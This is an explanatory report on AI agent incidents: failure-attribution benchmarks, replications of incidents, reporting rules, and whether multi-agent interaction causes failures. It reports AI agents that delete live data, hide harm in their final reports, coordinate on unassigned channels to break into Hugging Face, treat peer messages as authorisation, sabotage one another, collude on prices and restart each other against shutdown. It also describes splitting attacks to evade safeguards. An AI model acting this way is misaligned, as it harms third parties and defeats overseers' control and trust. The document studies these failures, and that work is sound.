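Researchers have labelled large numbers of laboratory failures to study what goes wrong in them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a classification called MAST. Its dataset now has 1,642 traces, or logs of runs, from seven frameworks for building systems of several language-model agents. MAST sorts the failures into 14 types in three categories:

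| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent keeps repeating a step |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent does not ask another for missing information |
| Checking the work | 24% | The agents stop before they have finished |

The second category includes cases where an agent's action does not match its own reasoning. These cases make up 13% of all failures, more than any other type in the category. A single agent can fail in this way, so the category does not measure only failures caused by interaction.

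Human annotators agreed closely on a small sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled most of the traces, with an agreement of 0.77 with people. The percentages therefore depend mainly on the model's labels, which are good but slightly less consistent than the annotators' labels.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a newer classification of 26 detailed failure types, based on 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs included every broad category but, on average, only 81% of the detailed types. Even samples of 2,000 runs sometimes missed a type. The rarest types include poor information sharing and sycophancy, in which an agent agrees too readily. An incident catalogue with only a few dozen multi-agent cases could easily contain no examples of either.

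Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, to test whether language models can do failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems answering real-world questions. Three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, and they were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. They worked from the logs rather than rerunning the systems, so each label is a judgement about what a correction would have done.

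### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the first tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, at best named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. It found the agent most often when it read the whole log at once, and the step most often when it went through the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the methods rarely or never found the right step.

Those scores are now out of date. Deng and colleagues reran the 2025 methods with GLM-5.2, a newer language model, and compared them with their own method, DeFA. In DeFA, a language model works out which steps used the results of earlier ones, picks out suspicious steps and traces their consequences. It then chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

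| Method on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 methods with GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Best of the same methods with GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 31.5% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Almost half of the improvement in finding the step seems to have come from the newer model. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 scores are averages over two types of system and tests with and without the correct answer. Jin and colleagues instead look for signs of the decisive step in a language model's internal activity. They report finding the right step 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points more often than the best rival method on the two parts of Who&When. Deng and colleagues did not include this approach in their comparison.

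DeFA does much better on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers insert the errors deliberately. On the part Deng and colleagues used, it found the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the right step in 80.3%. But simply reading the whole log once also found the right step in 69.7% of these cases, compared with 17.9% on the original dataset. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, or the experts' labels in the original dataset may be less reliable. Either way, a high score on inserted errors does not show that a method can find the cause of an unplanned incident.

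*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies another problem. A method may score higher simply because the labelled mistakes tend to occur at certain steps. If 40% of them were at step 1, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 40% without reading a log. The paper therefore measures how much a method improves on guesses based on position alone. It also cites studies arguing that asking which single step caused a failure often makes no sense, as the hotel booking illustrates.

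Model judges also disagree with one another. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judges received the same final response and correct answer but attributed the failure differently. About 75% of the failures in that study produced a plausible but unusable answer and no error message, so the software gave little indication of where to look for the cause.

Even the weak methods of 2025 were more useful for spotting patterns over many runs than for diagnosing single failures. For one system, all three agreed with the experts on which agent most often made the decisive error. This can help an engineer decide what to improve first, but an investigator needs to know what caused a particular failure.

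### From laboratory failures to incidents in the world

Incidents outside the laboratory rarely meet the assumptions behind these tests. In the Who&When systems, agents take turns, work for one owner and leave a complete log of at most 130 steps. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents posted to the same message board, and investigators had to estimate when most of the actions took place. The 2025 AWS outage happened because two programs changed the same records at the same time, and a model with one action per step does not represent simultaneous changes.

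The laboratory tasks also have a correct answer, so it is clear whether a run failed. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. Correcting the agent's own steps could not have made such a run an honest success, so under the formal definition it has no decisive error. An agent can also complete its task perfectly and still damage someone else's computer, so for incidents it is more useful to test whether a change would have prevented the harm.

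### How ROGUE-AI rebuilds an incident

Wang, Alam and colleagues applied this test on a large scale with a system called ROGUE-AI. They collected 253 incident reports and verified 244 against more detailed sources. Of these, 199 were eligible for replication because an action the agent chose caused the harm and researchers could recreate the incident without training a model. They grouped the eligible incidents by setting and cause, and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Language-model agents did most of the building, and a model from a different developer reviewed each replication.

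One replication covers a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the replication, a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and if the agent runs the software's tests to check its work, the tests erase 1,206 live records. A control version is the same except that the tests use a temporary database. Current models erased the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

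The estimated effect of the suspected cause is the difference between two rates:

effect = P(harm with the suspected cause) − P(harm without it).

At the end of each session, an ordinary program checks the files, payments or messages to determine whether harm occurred. This is more reliable than asking the agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

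### What an 89% success rate means

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications, but it counted a replication as successful if at least one session caused harm. Its main tests used five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, usually with three sessions each. If the risk of harm were 5% per session, there would be a 54% chance of harm in at least one of 15 sessions (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54).

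The researchers then investigated the 51 replications in which none of the five models had caused harm. They tried older or weaker models, and changed some replications by giving agents more turns or restoring details of the product. The total therefore depends a great deal on what counts as success:

| Standard | Replications that meet it |
|---|---|
| Significantly more harm than in the control, with current models | 32 (30%) |
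| Any harm with current models | 57 (53%) |
| Any harm, including older or weaker models | 80 (74%) |
| Any harm, including changed replications | 96 (89%) |

The first standard is the most relevant to whether a cause matters now. The second is less demanding and includes 23 replications where the difference from the control could be chance and two that had no control. Across all 108 replications, the five models caused harm in 18–33% of sessions with the suspected cause and in at most 1% of control sessions, which is good evidence that the suspected causes are dangerous on average.

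As with failure attribution, the results for individual incidents are less reliable than the averages. In five of the 32 strongest cases, the control differed in more than the suspected cause. The researchers also had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. Harm occurred in roughly a third of sessions in both sets, but in five of the 11 cases, the incident recurred in one version and not the other.

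### Replications with several agents

Only eight of the 199 eligible incidents had a multi-agent setting, but ROGUE-AI's multi-agent tests produced some of its clearest results, with seven of nine replications meeting the strictest standard. In one, an agent sent account balances from a shared workspace to someone who should not have received them in 20 of 30 sessions with one model and in none of 60 controls. The tests reproduced the incident in which a coded message made a trading bot transfer tokens only with Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model.

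The control in these tests generally removes the suspected hazard but keeps the other agents. A positive result can therefore show that a certain message leads to harm, but not whether a group of agents does worse than one agent with the same information.

The researchers also rebuilt the opening of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents with impossible tasks started asking one another for help. They could not recreate the flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure that the later attack depended on. They ran 70 agents, each in its own container, on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Half could not finish their tasks because another agent had the key they needed. A line in the configuration listed a message board, but nobody had told the agents to use it.

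The first request for a key appeared after 62 seconds, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key eventually posted a request. When the line listed a read-only site instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. Wang and colleagues calculated that such a difference would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. They treated the agents as independent, but all 35 read posts by other agents, so one early request may have prompted more.

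In a further run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other agents, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. But this run also included a sentence about scoring that does not appear in the reports of the original incident and may have made the agents more eager to finish.

The rebuilt board also made coordination easier to start than it had been at OpenAI, where the agents had to turn a software package server into a message board. The messages had no effect, because none of the 233 agents that held keys across the runs opened the board. The replication shows that blocked agents will readily ask for help on a channel nobody assigned to them, but it doesn't show whether the board made the real attack possible.

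### Why reproducing the harm does not prove its cause

A replication shows that a cause can produce the harm, but other causes may produce it too. An agent may erase a database because its tests use the live site's database, because it confused two databases, or because someone gave it a misleading instruction. If all three would lead to the same deletion, reproducing it with a shared database does not show which was present in the original incident. The control rules out the task alone as the cause of the harm in the rebuilt version, but it can't fill gaps in the record of what happened at Replit.

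The result also depends on the model and the software around it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna erased nothing in 60 sessions of the Replit test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erased data in one of three sessions with the researchers' own software, but in none of three with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, where it stopped to ask for permission. Wang and colleagues note that public reports seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions or the conversation before the harmful action. Researchers replicating an incident have to fill these gaps with plausible defaults.

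The repair process also favours positive results, because it covered only replications that had failed to produce harm and so could raise the total but not lower it. The researchers limited the repairs to what the reports and products supported and made the same changes to the controls. They also took four successful replications, removed from each a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the reports, and retested them. All four still produced harm. These checks make the results more credible but do not remove the bias.

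A failure to reproduce an incident is weak evidence against the proposed cause. Of the 51 replications that initially produced no harm, 11 needed a product detail that the incident report had left out, such as whether the program displayed images in an agent's answer. Eight of those 11 reproduced the harm once the researchers added the missing detail. Twelve replications still produced no harm in the end, mostly because the reports described the harmful action but little of what led up to it.

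Wang and colleagues also tested for causes within sessions. They stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step, changed one thing, and had the same model choose again five times. For example, they removed pressure from the task or added a warning about the danger. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the risk of harm by half or more, and in 62 of those, two or more changes each did so. Just over half of the sessions with an identifiable cause therefore had more than one, like the hotel booking.

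### Which records can test which causes

What investigators can test depends on which records survive. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to divide the possible causes of an agent incident into three types and match them to the evidence needed:

| Type of cause | What it includes | Most relevant records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, histories of changes |
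| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | User prompts, web pages and other inputs, and details of each tool's state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Reasoning text, actions and outputs |

Reasoning text and actions can also provide evidence about the other two types, as can timestamps and identifiers. "Cognitive error" describes a visible fault in what an agent did and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

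The types describe a chain, so one failure can involve all three. In the hotel booking, the researcher's wrong price looks like a cognitive error, but the cause would be contextual if the page showed €120 when the agent opened it and changed later, as it may have. Only a copy of what the agent saw could settle this. If the checker had skipped its check because training had rewarded quick approvals, that would be a system factor, and investigators would need the training records.

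According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator who wants to rebuild the incident also needs the exact version of the model, its settings, including any random seeds, and access to the model itself. METR had neither the main model from the Hugging Face attack nor its training records, so it could not test where the agents' behaviour had come from.

The framework mainly covers one agent at a time. It has no separate category for other agents, whose messages would count as part of the context. This works well enough when one company keeps all the logs. But if two companies' agents interact, an investigator would need both sets of logs and a way to match their times and identifiers.

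### What developers have to report and keep

Laws on incident reporting require much less than these tests do. The EU's AI Act imposes a duty to report serious incidents. The third draft of its accompanying code of practice, from 2025, went further and committed companies that signed it to report the chain of events and analyse the root causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not yet explained how to do such an analysis or what evidence to base it on.

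California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On its reporting form, the state must ask for the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Such a report can alert officials to an incident, but it would not let them test an explanation of it.

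Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include redacted excerpts from the logs, the exact model and system version, and basic information about the tools. They also recommend that developers keep complete logs, change histories and details of how the agent used each tool, and make them available to investigators on request. For severe incidents, investigators might also need access to the model, perhaps at the developer's offices.

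How long logs are kept can matter as much as what they contain. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Outside researchers found the agents' messages on DseWiki about two months after most of them had appeared. An operator with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the matching logs unless it had noticed the problem itself. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents handle money, use people's accounts or do other work where incidents could be severe.

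### Who should investigate

Testing a proposed cause also requires someone who can combine the evidence, and Ezell and colleagues compare three options. Public databases can gather cases from many companies but don't have the logs. Developers have the logs for their own systems, but nobody outside checks their analysis, and they have little reason to publish unflattering findings. Governments could require evidence from several companies and set standards for analysing it. This would be especially useful when an incident involves two firms' agents, because neither firm could investigate the other.

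The main objection is confidentiality. Complete logs may contain users' personal information, and records of a model's design or training may reveal trade secrets. Companies may also be unsure what they can legally store or share, and worry that detailed records will make them liable. A public investigator could keep the evidence secret, but outsiders would then have to trust its conclusions, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise. The researchers suggest publishing part of the data or regular summaries of trends, which would help the public notice patterns but rarely be enough to recheck an individual case.

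Rebuilding an incident costs far less than investigating the original records. A replication in ROGUE-AI cost $3.28 on average, from finding the report to running five models. METR's team used about $400,000 of computing credit to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, in addition to the investigators' time. A regulator could afford to rebuild almost every publicly reported incident to find out which dangers still affect current models. It would still need the original logs to establish what happened in a particular case, so it might reserve full investigations for the most serious incidents and require companies to keep their records long enough for it to choose which to investigate.

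## What the incidents share and whether interaction explains them

Researchers who reconstruct incidents usually test a specific cause, such as a shared database or a misleading message. A much broader possibility is that acting as a group causes the failures. If agents do things together that none of them would have done alone, testing them one at a time can't show whether they are safe. Comparing known incidents takes little effort and may reveal signs of this, but an experiment would be far more conclusive.

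### Seven features in eleven cases

The comparison below uses seven features:

- **Unintended medium:** agents exchanged messages through something nobody had provided for that purpose.
- **Blocked task:** agents could not finish their task as instructed.
- **Similar agents:** the agents were copies of one model or program, or followed rules of the same form.
- **Response to peers:** an agent acted because of something another agent had done or written.
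- **Late detection:** more than a day passed before anyone who could intervene noticed.
- **Return:** the behaviour came back after someone had cleaned up or changed the system.
- **Gaps in the record:** the public record leaves at least one of the five questions unanswered.

Anderson describes two of the cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in August 2026. He is research strategist at the foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems. The first case is the 2025 espionage campaign by a hacking group known as GTG-1002, which had Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks that other Claude agents carried out. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept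 malicious code. Instances of Mythos 5 also coordinated across test runs through public code repositories.

| Case | Unintended medium | Blocked task | Similar agents | Response to peers | Late detection | Return | Gaps in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | No | No | Unknown | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Book prices, 2011 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
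| US Treasuries, 2014 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Sterling, 2016 | No | No | Unknown | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Waymo's horns, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| AWS outage, 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Project Vend, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos 5 tests, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
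| German wiki, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The $47,000 loop is missing because the evidence for it is too thin, and the Earth-science group's failures are missing because hardly any depended on interaction.

Some of the marks are judgement calls. The two booksellers' programs count as similar because both multiplied a rival's price by a fixed number, although only one undercut the rival. The three market events are marked "unknown" for similarity because nobody has published the trading programs' rules.

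Only the Hugging Face attack has all seven features. It is also the best-documented language-model incident, so investigators could establish things about it that remain unknown for the others. If the Mythos 5 tests were equally well documented, their row might stay the same or change a lot.

### What selection explains

All five cases with language-model agents involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three cases with an unintended medium became public between July and September 2026, and two of them involve OpenAI. These cases may reflect the training methods of one or two companies in one year rather than how agents behave in general.

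The German wiki is weak evidence that agents often set up message boards, because the researchers were looking for them. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because OpenAI found the board only when it looked for the cause of an intrusion that Hugging Face had noticed.

The definition of a multi-agent incident also excludes agents that misbehave separately, which would be some of the most useful comparisons. The eight cases without an unintended medium don't provide these comparisons. In six of them, the programs could not write messages at all, and in the other two, Project Vend and the GTG-1002 campaign, people had already arranged for the agents to work together.

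Under the same definition, almost any case would get a "yes" for response to peers. That column also combines reacting to a peer's behaviour with treating that behaviour as a justification. A pricing program that multiplies a rival's price does only the first. Investigators can look for justifications only where they have the agents' reasoning, and outsiders have read that reasoning in bulk in only one of the eleven cases, the Hugging Face attack.

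The agents were also similar to one another in every incident where this is known, so the incidents provide no comparison with mixed groups. But a company that runs many agents will often run copies of one model, including when nothing goes wrong. To learn whether similarity is dangerous, researchers would need to know how often mixed groups fail.

Late detection can make an incident more likely to enter a catalogue, because a problem that lasts for weeks leaves more traces. An incident that seems to have been detected late may also have had an early warning that was not acted on. According to OpenAI, one of its agents first left a message for others on 12 May, and an internal team saw such activity in late May. The people who handled the server outage in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted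 the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

A problem may return after a clean-up only because the original conditions are still there, so its return doesn't prove that a group persisted. OpenAI had erased the old messages before it launched the agents that built the July board, but those agents came from the same model, faced the same kind of task and had storage they could all write to. Waymo's cars started honking again after a software update, probably for a similar reason, and there is no reason to think they had kept a plan.

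The blocked-task feature has much better support, even though only one case has a clear "yes", because OpenAI could compare tasks within the incident. Before the attack, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

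(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Selection by journalists or catalogue editors can't produce that ratio, since OpenAI knew the full list of tasks. The ratio still doesn't show that being blocked was enough, because agents also spend longer on tasks they can't solve, which gives them more time to come across a board. Unsolved tasks are also not quite the same as impossible ones. The 198 tasks are 22% of the total, a smaller share than the benchmark's creators believe to be impossible, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer also accepted answers found by another route.

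### The argument that the group changed its members

Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. Applied to the Hugging Face attack, his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents could read one another's messages and discoveries.
2. Some of them gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.
3. This influence led agents to do things they would otherwise have held back from.
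4. Agents used methods that others had found, and so could do things they could not have done alone.
5. The group was therefore more dangerous than its members, and tests of single agents would have missed part of the danger.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The agents' reasoning directly supports the second. One agent, for example, continued because its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". But it isn't clear how many agents took others' participation as permission, because METR's analysis of motives did not include a count.

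The argument depends most on the third premise. The best evidence for it is an episode that OpenAI reports. An agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems reasoned that its instructions did not cover harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. This is close to a before-and-after comparison within a single run, although the first agent might have reasoned its way to continuing without the message.

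Agents also restrained each other. One agent's veto stopped another from emailing a dataset's owner, and OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. If messages from peers can restrain agents as well as encourage them, what a group does may depend heavily on which messages appear first.

The fourth premise is about ability rather than willingness, and it has more support. For example, some experiments on the scorer produced results that only other agents could receive. However, most of METR's examples of things a single agent could not have achieved come from the work on the scorer and the test environment, not from the attack on Hugging Face.

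There is good evidence that the board increased what agents could do, but only a few striking cases as evidence that it changed what they were willing to do. Anderson calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative, partly because OpenAI has not said how much alignment training the models had received. He also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have been unusually easy to influence, because the messages justified what they were doing anyway.

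Anderson also predicts that groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals, since an agent with a large goal needs more help and has more reason to recruit. The Hugging Face agents did look for help when they were stuck, but they kept to the modest goal of passing a test. Anderson accepts that the evidence from this incident is mixed.

### Corrigibility and ethics in groups

Anderson cites two pieces of research that make the general claim more plausible. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

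In an invented example, two agents maintain a website, and each has an instruction to restart the other if it stops working. The website's owner tells the first agent to stop, and it does. The second agent notices and restarts it. The owner then stops the second agent, and the first restarts that one. Each agent has obeyed every command addressed to it, but the owner can't shut the system down by giving one command at a time. A group can therefore be harder to control than its members even when no agent persuades another to do anything and no agent's motives change.

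A related theoretical paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), models the problem as a game between two agents that can always choose to ask a person for supervision. Earlier work on single agents had suggested that an agent stays corrigible if it is uncertain what people want. For a version in which one agent defends against an adversary, the paper derives what the defender must believe about the game and about human rationality to stay corrigible. An agent that defers to people when working alone may therefore need different beliefs to keep doing so when it has an opponent.

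Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. This finding is closer to the third premise because it compares a group with a single agent. But people designed those organisations, whereas the agents at OpenAI found one another, so the result can't establish what happened on the message board.

In the GTG-1002 campaign, each agent saw only a harmless-looking piece of the work, so a safeguard that judged the pieces separately could miss the harmful whole. The agents did not need to influence one another's values for this to happen. The case is strong evidence that monitoring agents separately has limits. Because human attackers arranged the division of labour, however, it is only weak evidence about what agents do when left to themselves.

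All this fits the warning in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written a year before the Hugging Face attack, that agents that are each safe are not necessarily safe together. The guide covers organisations that control all of their own agents. It lists six ways such systems fail, including conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. It focuses on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones.

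### Agents that were already inclined to cheat

One rival explanation is that the board brought together agents that would have misbehaved anyway. Suppose 5% of 10,000 agents are ready to attack an outside company. These 500 search for ways to cheat, and 90% of them find the board, while only 1% of the other 9,500 find it. The board then has 450 willing agents and 95 others, so 83% of its users are ready to attack even though no agent has influenced another.

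The near-universal participation METR found on the board therefore fits either explanation. The transcripts can't show which is right because they include no comparison group of agents that faced the same tasks but never found the board.

OpenAI's review of training also suggests that agents were already inclined this way. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and training then rewarded this behaviour. But agents had been leaving each other messages in training since May, so even these rates may not show what isolated agents would do.

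Sorting, meaning differences in which agents found the board, can't fully explain why participation jumped after news of a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, because some of the agents that joined in were on the board before the news. Something on the board changed what they did, but it need not have been persuasion. An agent may have been willing to break in all along and lacked only a way to do it.

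### Training to work under another agent

Another explanation is how developers prepare models to work in teams. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among subagents. A good subagent follows the orchestrator's instructions without requiring proof of its authority. If this behavior carries over to messages from strangers, a subagent may accept an assignment it should have ignored.

OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorised communication began in this way. It lets agents delegate work to one another in some training tasks, and it found rare cases in which agents without delegation features communicated through side channels instead. Often an agent had left a note for its own later use, and others noticed it and realised they could use the same place. OpenAI also found that severe cases, such as sharing data, became more common as training went on. This is consistent with its explanation,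 but many other things change during training, including how capable a model is and how often it cheats.

According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that subagent training was also an important reason the agents deferred to one another. Several agents did reason as subordinates. One that had agreed to a risky experiment wrote, "We should obey collective." But most agents joined the attack without mentioning an assignment, so deference may explain how the agents organised themselves better than why most of them took part.

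The Mythos 5 tests are a useful check because they involve another developer. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but he has not confirmed this. If Anthropic doesn't, subagent training is a somewhat weaker explanation. He would be less worried if subagent training were responsible, since the alternative is that models learn to recruit others as a generally useful strategy.

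Developers could test whether particular training causes a behaviour by leaving that training out. In Vending Bench Arena, where agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic suspected that the cause was training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has published the same test for subagent training and message boards.

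### Faulty tasks and weak isolation

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks in an environment with security holes. This explanation doesn't require the group to play any special role. On this account, any agent that keeps trying long enough will eventually try something forbidden, and many agents whose tasks share the same fault will do so at about the same time. Anderson similarly distinguishes between bad behaviour that spreads from agent to agent and behaviour that some feature of a shared environment triggers in many agents at once.

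OpenAI's tests after the incident support this to some extent. The rate at which a model compromised infrastructure while working on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The setting clearly matters a great deal, but this drop doesn't identify the cause of the incident, just as the improvement from firmer instructions in Project Vend didn't identify the cause of the failures there.

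Impossible tasks alone were not enough to make agents use the board either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000 and the tasks were evenly distributed, about 4,400 agents would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. About 1,200 agents used the board, so at least seven in ten of those with unsolved tasks would not have used it. OpenAI reports that agents with very high reasoning effort drove the incident, which may partly explain why some agents used the board and others didn't.

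These explanations can all be partly right. An impossible task could have started an agent looking for a way out, weak isolation could have let it find the board, and its training could have made it take the messages there seriously. In that case, removing any one of these causes might have prevented the attack, as in the hotel booking with two decisive errors.

### A group against independent agents

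Experiments can hold more of these conditions constant. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several, including a comparison between a coordinating group and agents working alone. Both searched, with permission, for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The group had 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, the same instructions and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

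The two methods did not use equal amounts of computing, so the fairest comparison is by tokens per flaw. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were:

| | Group with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core code | About 203,000 | About 310,000 |

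The independent agents had been told to look in the core code, but roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. The last row adjusts for this but still counts all the group's tokens, including those spent outside the core code. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in the core code. The independent agents' figure is uncertain because it rests on only 21 finds. If flaws turn up randomly at a steady rate, 21 finds are compatible with anything from about 200,000 to 500,000 tokens per flaw.

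Besides having a forum, agents in the group could choose where to search, and they built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Giving independent agents the same freedom would show how much of the advantage came from communication. The totals also don't show that the two methods mostly found different flaws, with only 12 in common.

For the Hugging Face attack, the result is a reason not to assume that a group is much more capable than the same number of separate agents. Anderson replies, plausibly, that coordination helps more in real attacks than in this task, because attackers must combine several weaknesses and act before the defenders respond. The experiment measured success at permitted work, so it is not evidence about whether being in a group makes agents more willing to break rules.

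### Three agents in one codebase

Anthropic also studied conflict, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to translate a Python program into a different language. All three worked on the same machine, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

Agents of every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked other agents out and disguised their own software as another agent's. How the conflict ended depended greatly on the model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, whereas most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some truces, a Mythos model first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

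Interaction was necessary here, since an agent alone would have had no other agent to lock out. The conflicting instructions were enough to cause the conflict without a bad influence. Copies of one model can therefore fight or collude, depending on whether they treat each other as obstacles or as help. The same persistence could explain both this conflict and the Hugging Face attack, since a persistent agent attacks whatever is in its way, and in the codebase that was another agent.

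A version in which the agents knew about one another from the start would show how much of the sabotage came from the initial misunderstanding. In many of the peaceful episodes, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised and asked for a person to step in, so telling them earlier might have prevented much of the sabotage.

Agents can also cause problems when they settle a conflict peacefully. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to resolve their dispute with a performance contest between the languages, which no person had approved, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for.

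### Similar choices without any influence

Agents that behave alike may not have influenced one another. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model on the same programming project, 18 gave their first branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents that shared a queue for computing jobs each independently decided to send requests many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

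The Hugging Face transcripts contain both kinds of similarity, copied and apparently independent. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the message board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent invented mailboxes again, and METR believes it did so independently. The next day a third agent looked at somebody else's mailbox and explicitly decided to copy the idea. Without the agents' reasoning, all three cases would have looked like one convention spreading among the agents on the message board.

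This weakens any argument that infers social influence from uniform behaviour alone. The behaviour is no less dangerous, because if a thousand copies will all make the same bad decision in the same situation, preventing them from communicating won't help much.

Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied the actual spread of harmful ideas between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce. He suggests that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would spread in a real group.

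### Experiments with a channel removed

A pricing game comes closest to the missing comparison. Anthropic put three to eight agents in charge of competing shops with identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. In theory, customers buy from the cheapest shop, so the shops undercut one another until almost no profit is left. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

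The agents still colluded when Anthropic removed every direct channel between them. They could see one another's prices on a public list and matched them to the penny. Direct channels were not necessary for collusion, although they may have made it faster or more profitable. Anthropic doesn't report the difference in profits with and without these channels, which would show how much they added.

The list of prices was a shared medium, so the agents in this test were not isolated. Researchers who remove a message board from an experiment have to make sure that the agents can't pass information through something else. The agents at OpenAI used several routes, and closing only the main one might have changed little.

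Another experiment did compare groups with single agents. Anthropic had four agents discuss a decision, such as whom to hire, and then vote. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was given to only one agent. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

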